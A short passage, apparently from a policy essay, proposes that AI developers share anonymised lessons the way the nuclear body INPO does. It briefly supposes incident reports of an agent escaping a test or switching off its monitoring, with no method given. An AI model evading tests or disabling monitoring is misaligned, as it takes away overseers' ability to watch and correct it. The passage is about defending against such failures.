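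Developers could still share what they learn, as INPO does, without agreeing on how to grade a model. INPO posts useful lessons from its inspections on a private website, with the plant's name removed. A similar site for AI could describe how an agent escaped a test or switched off its monitoring, so other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness.
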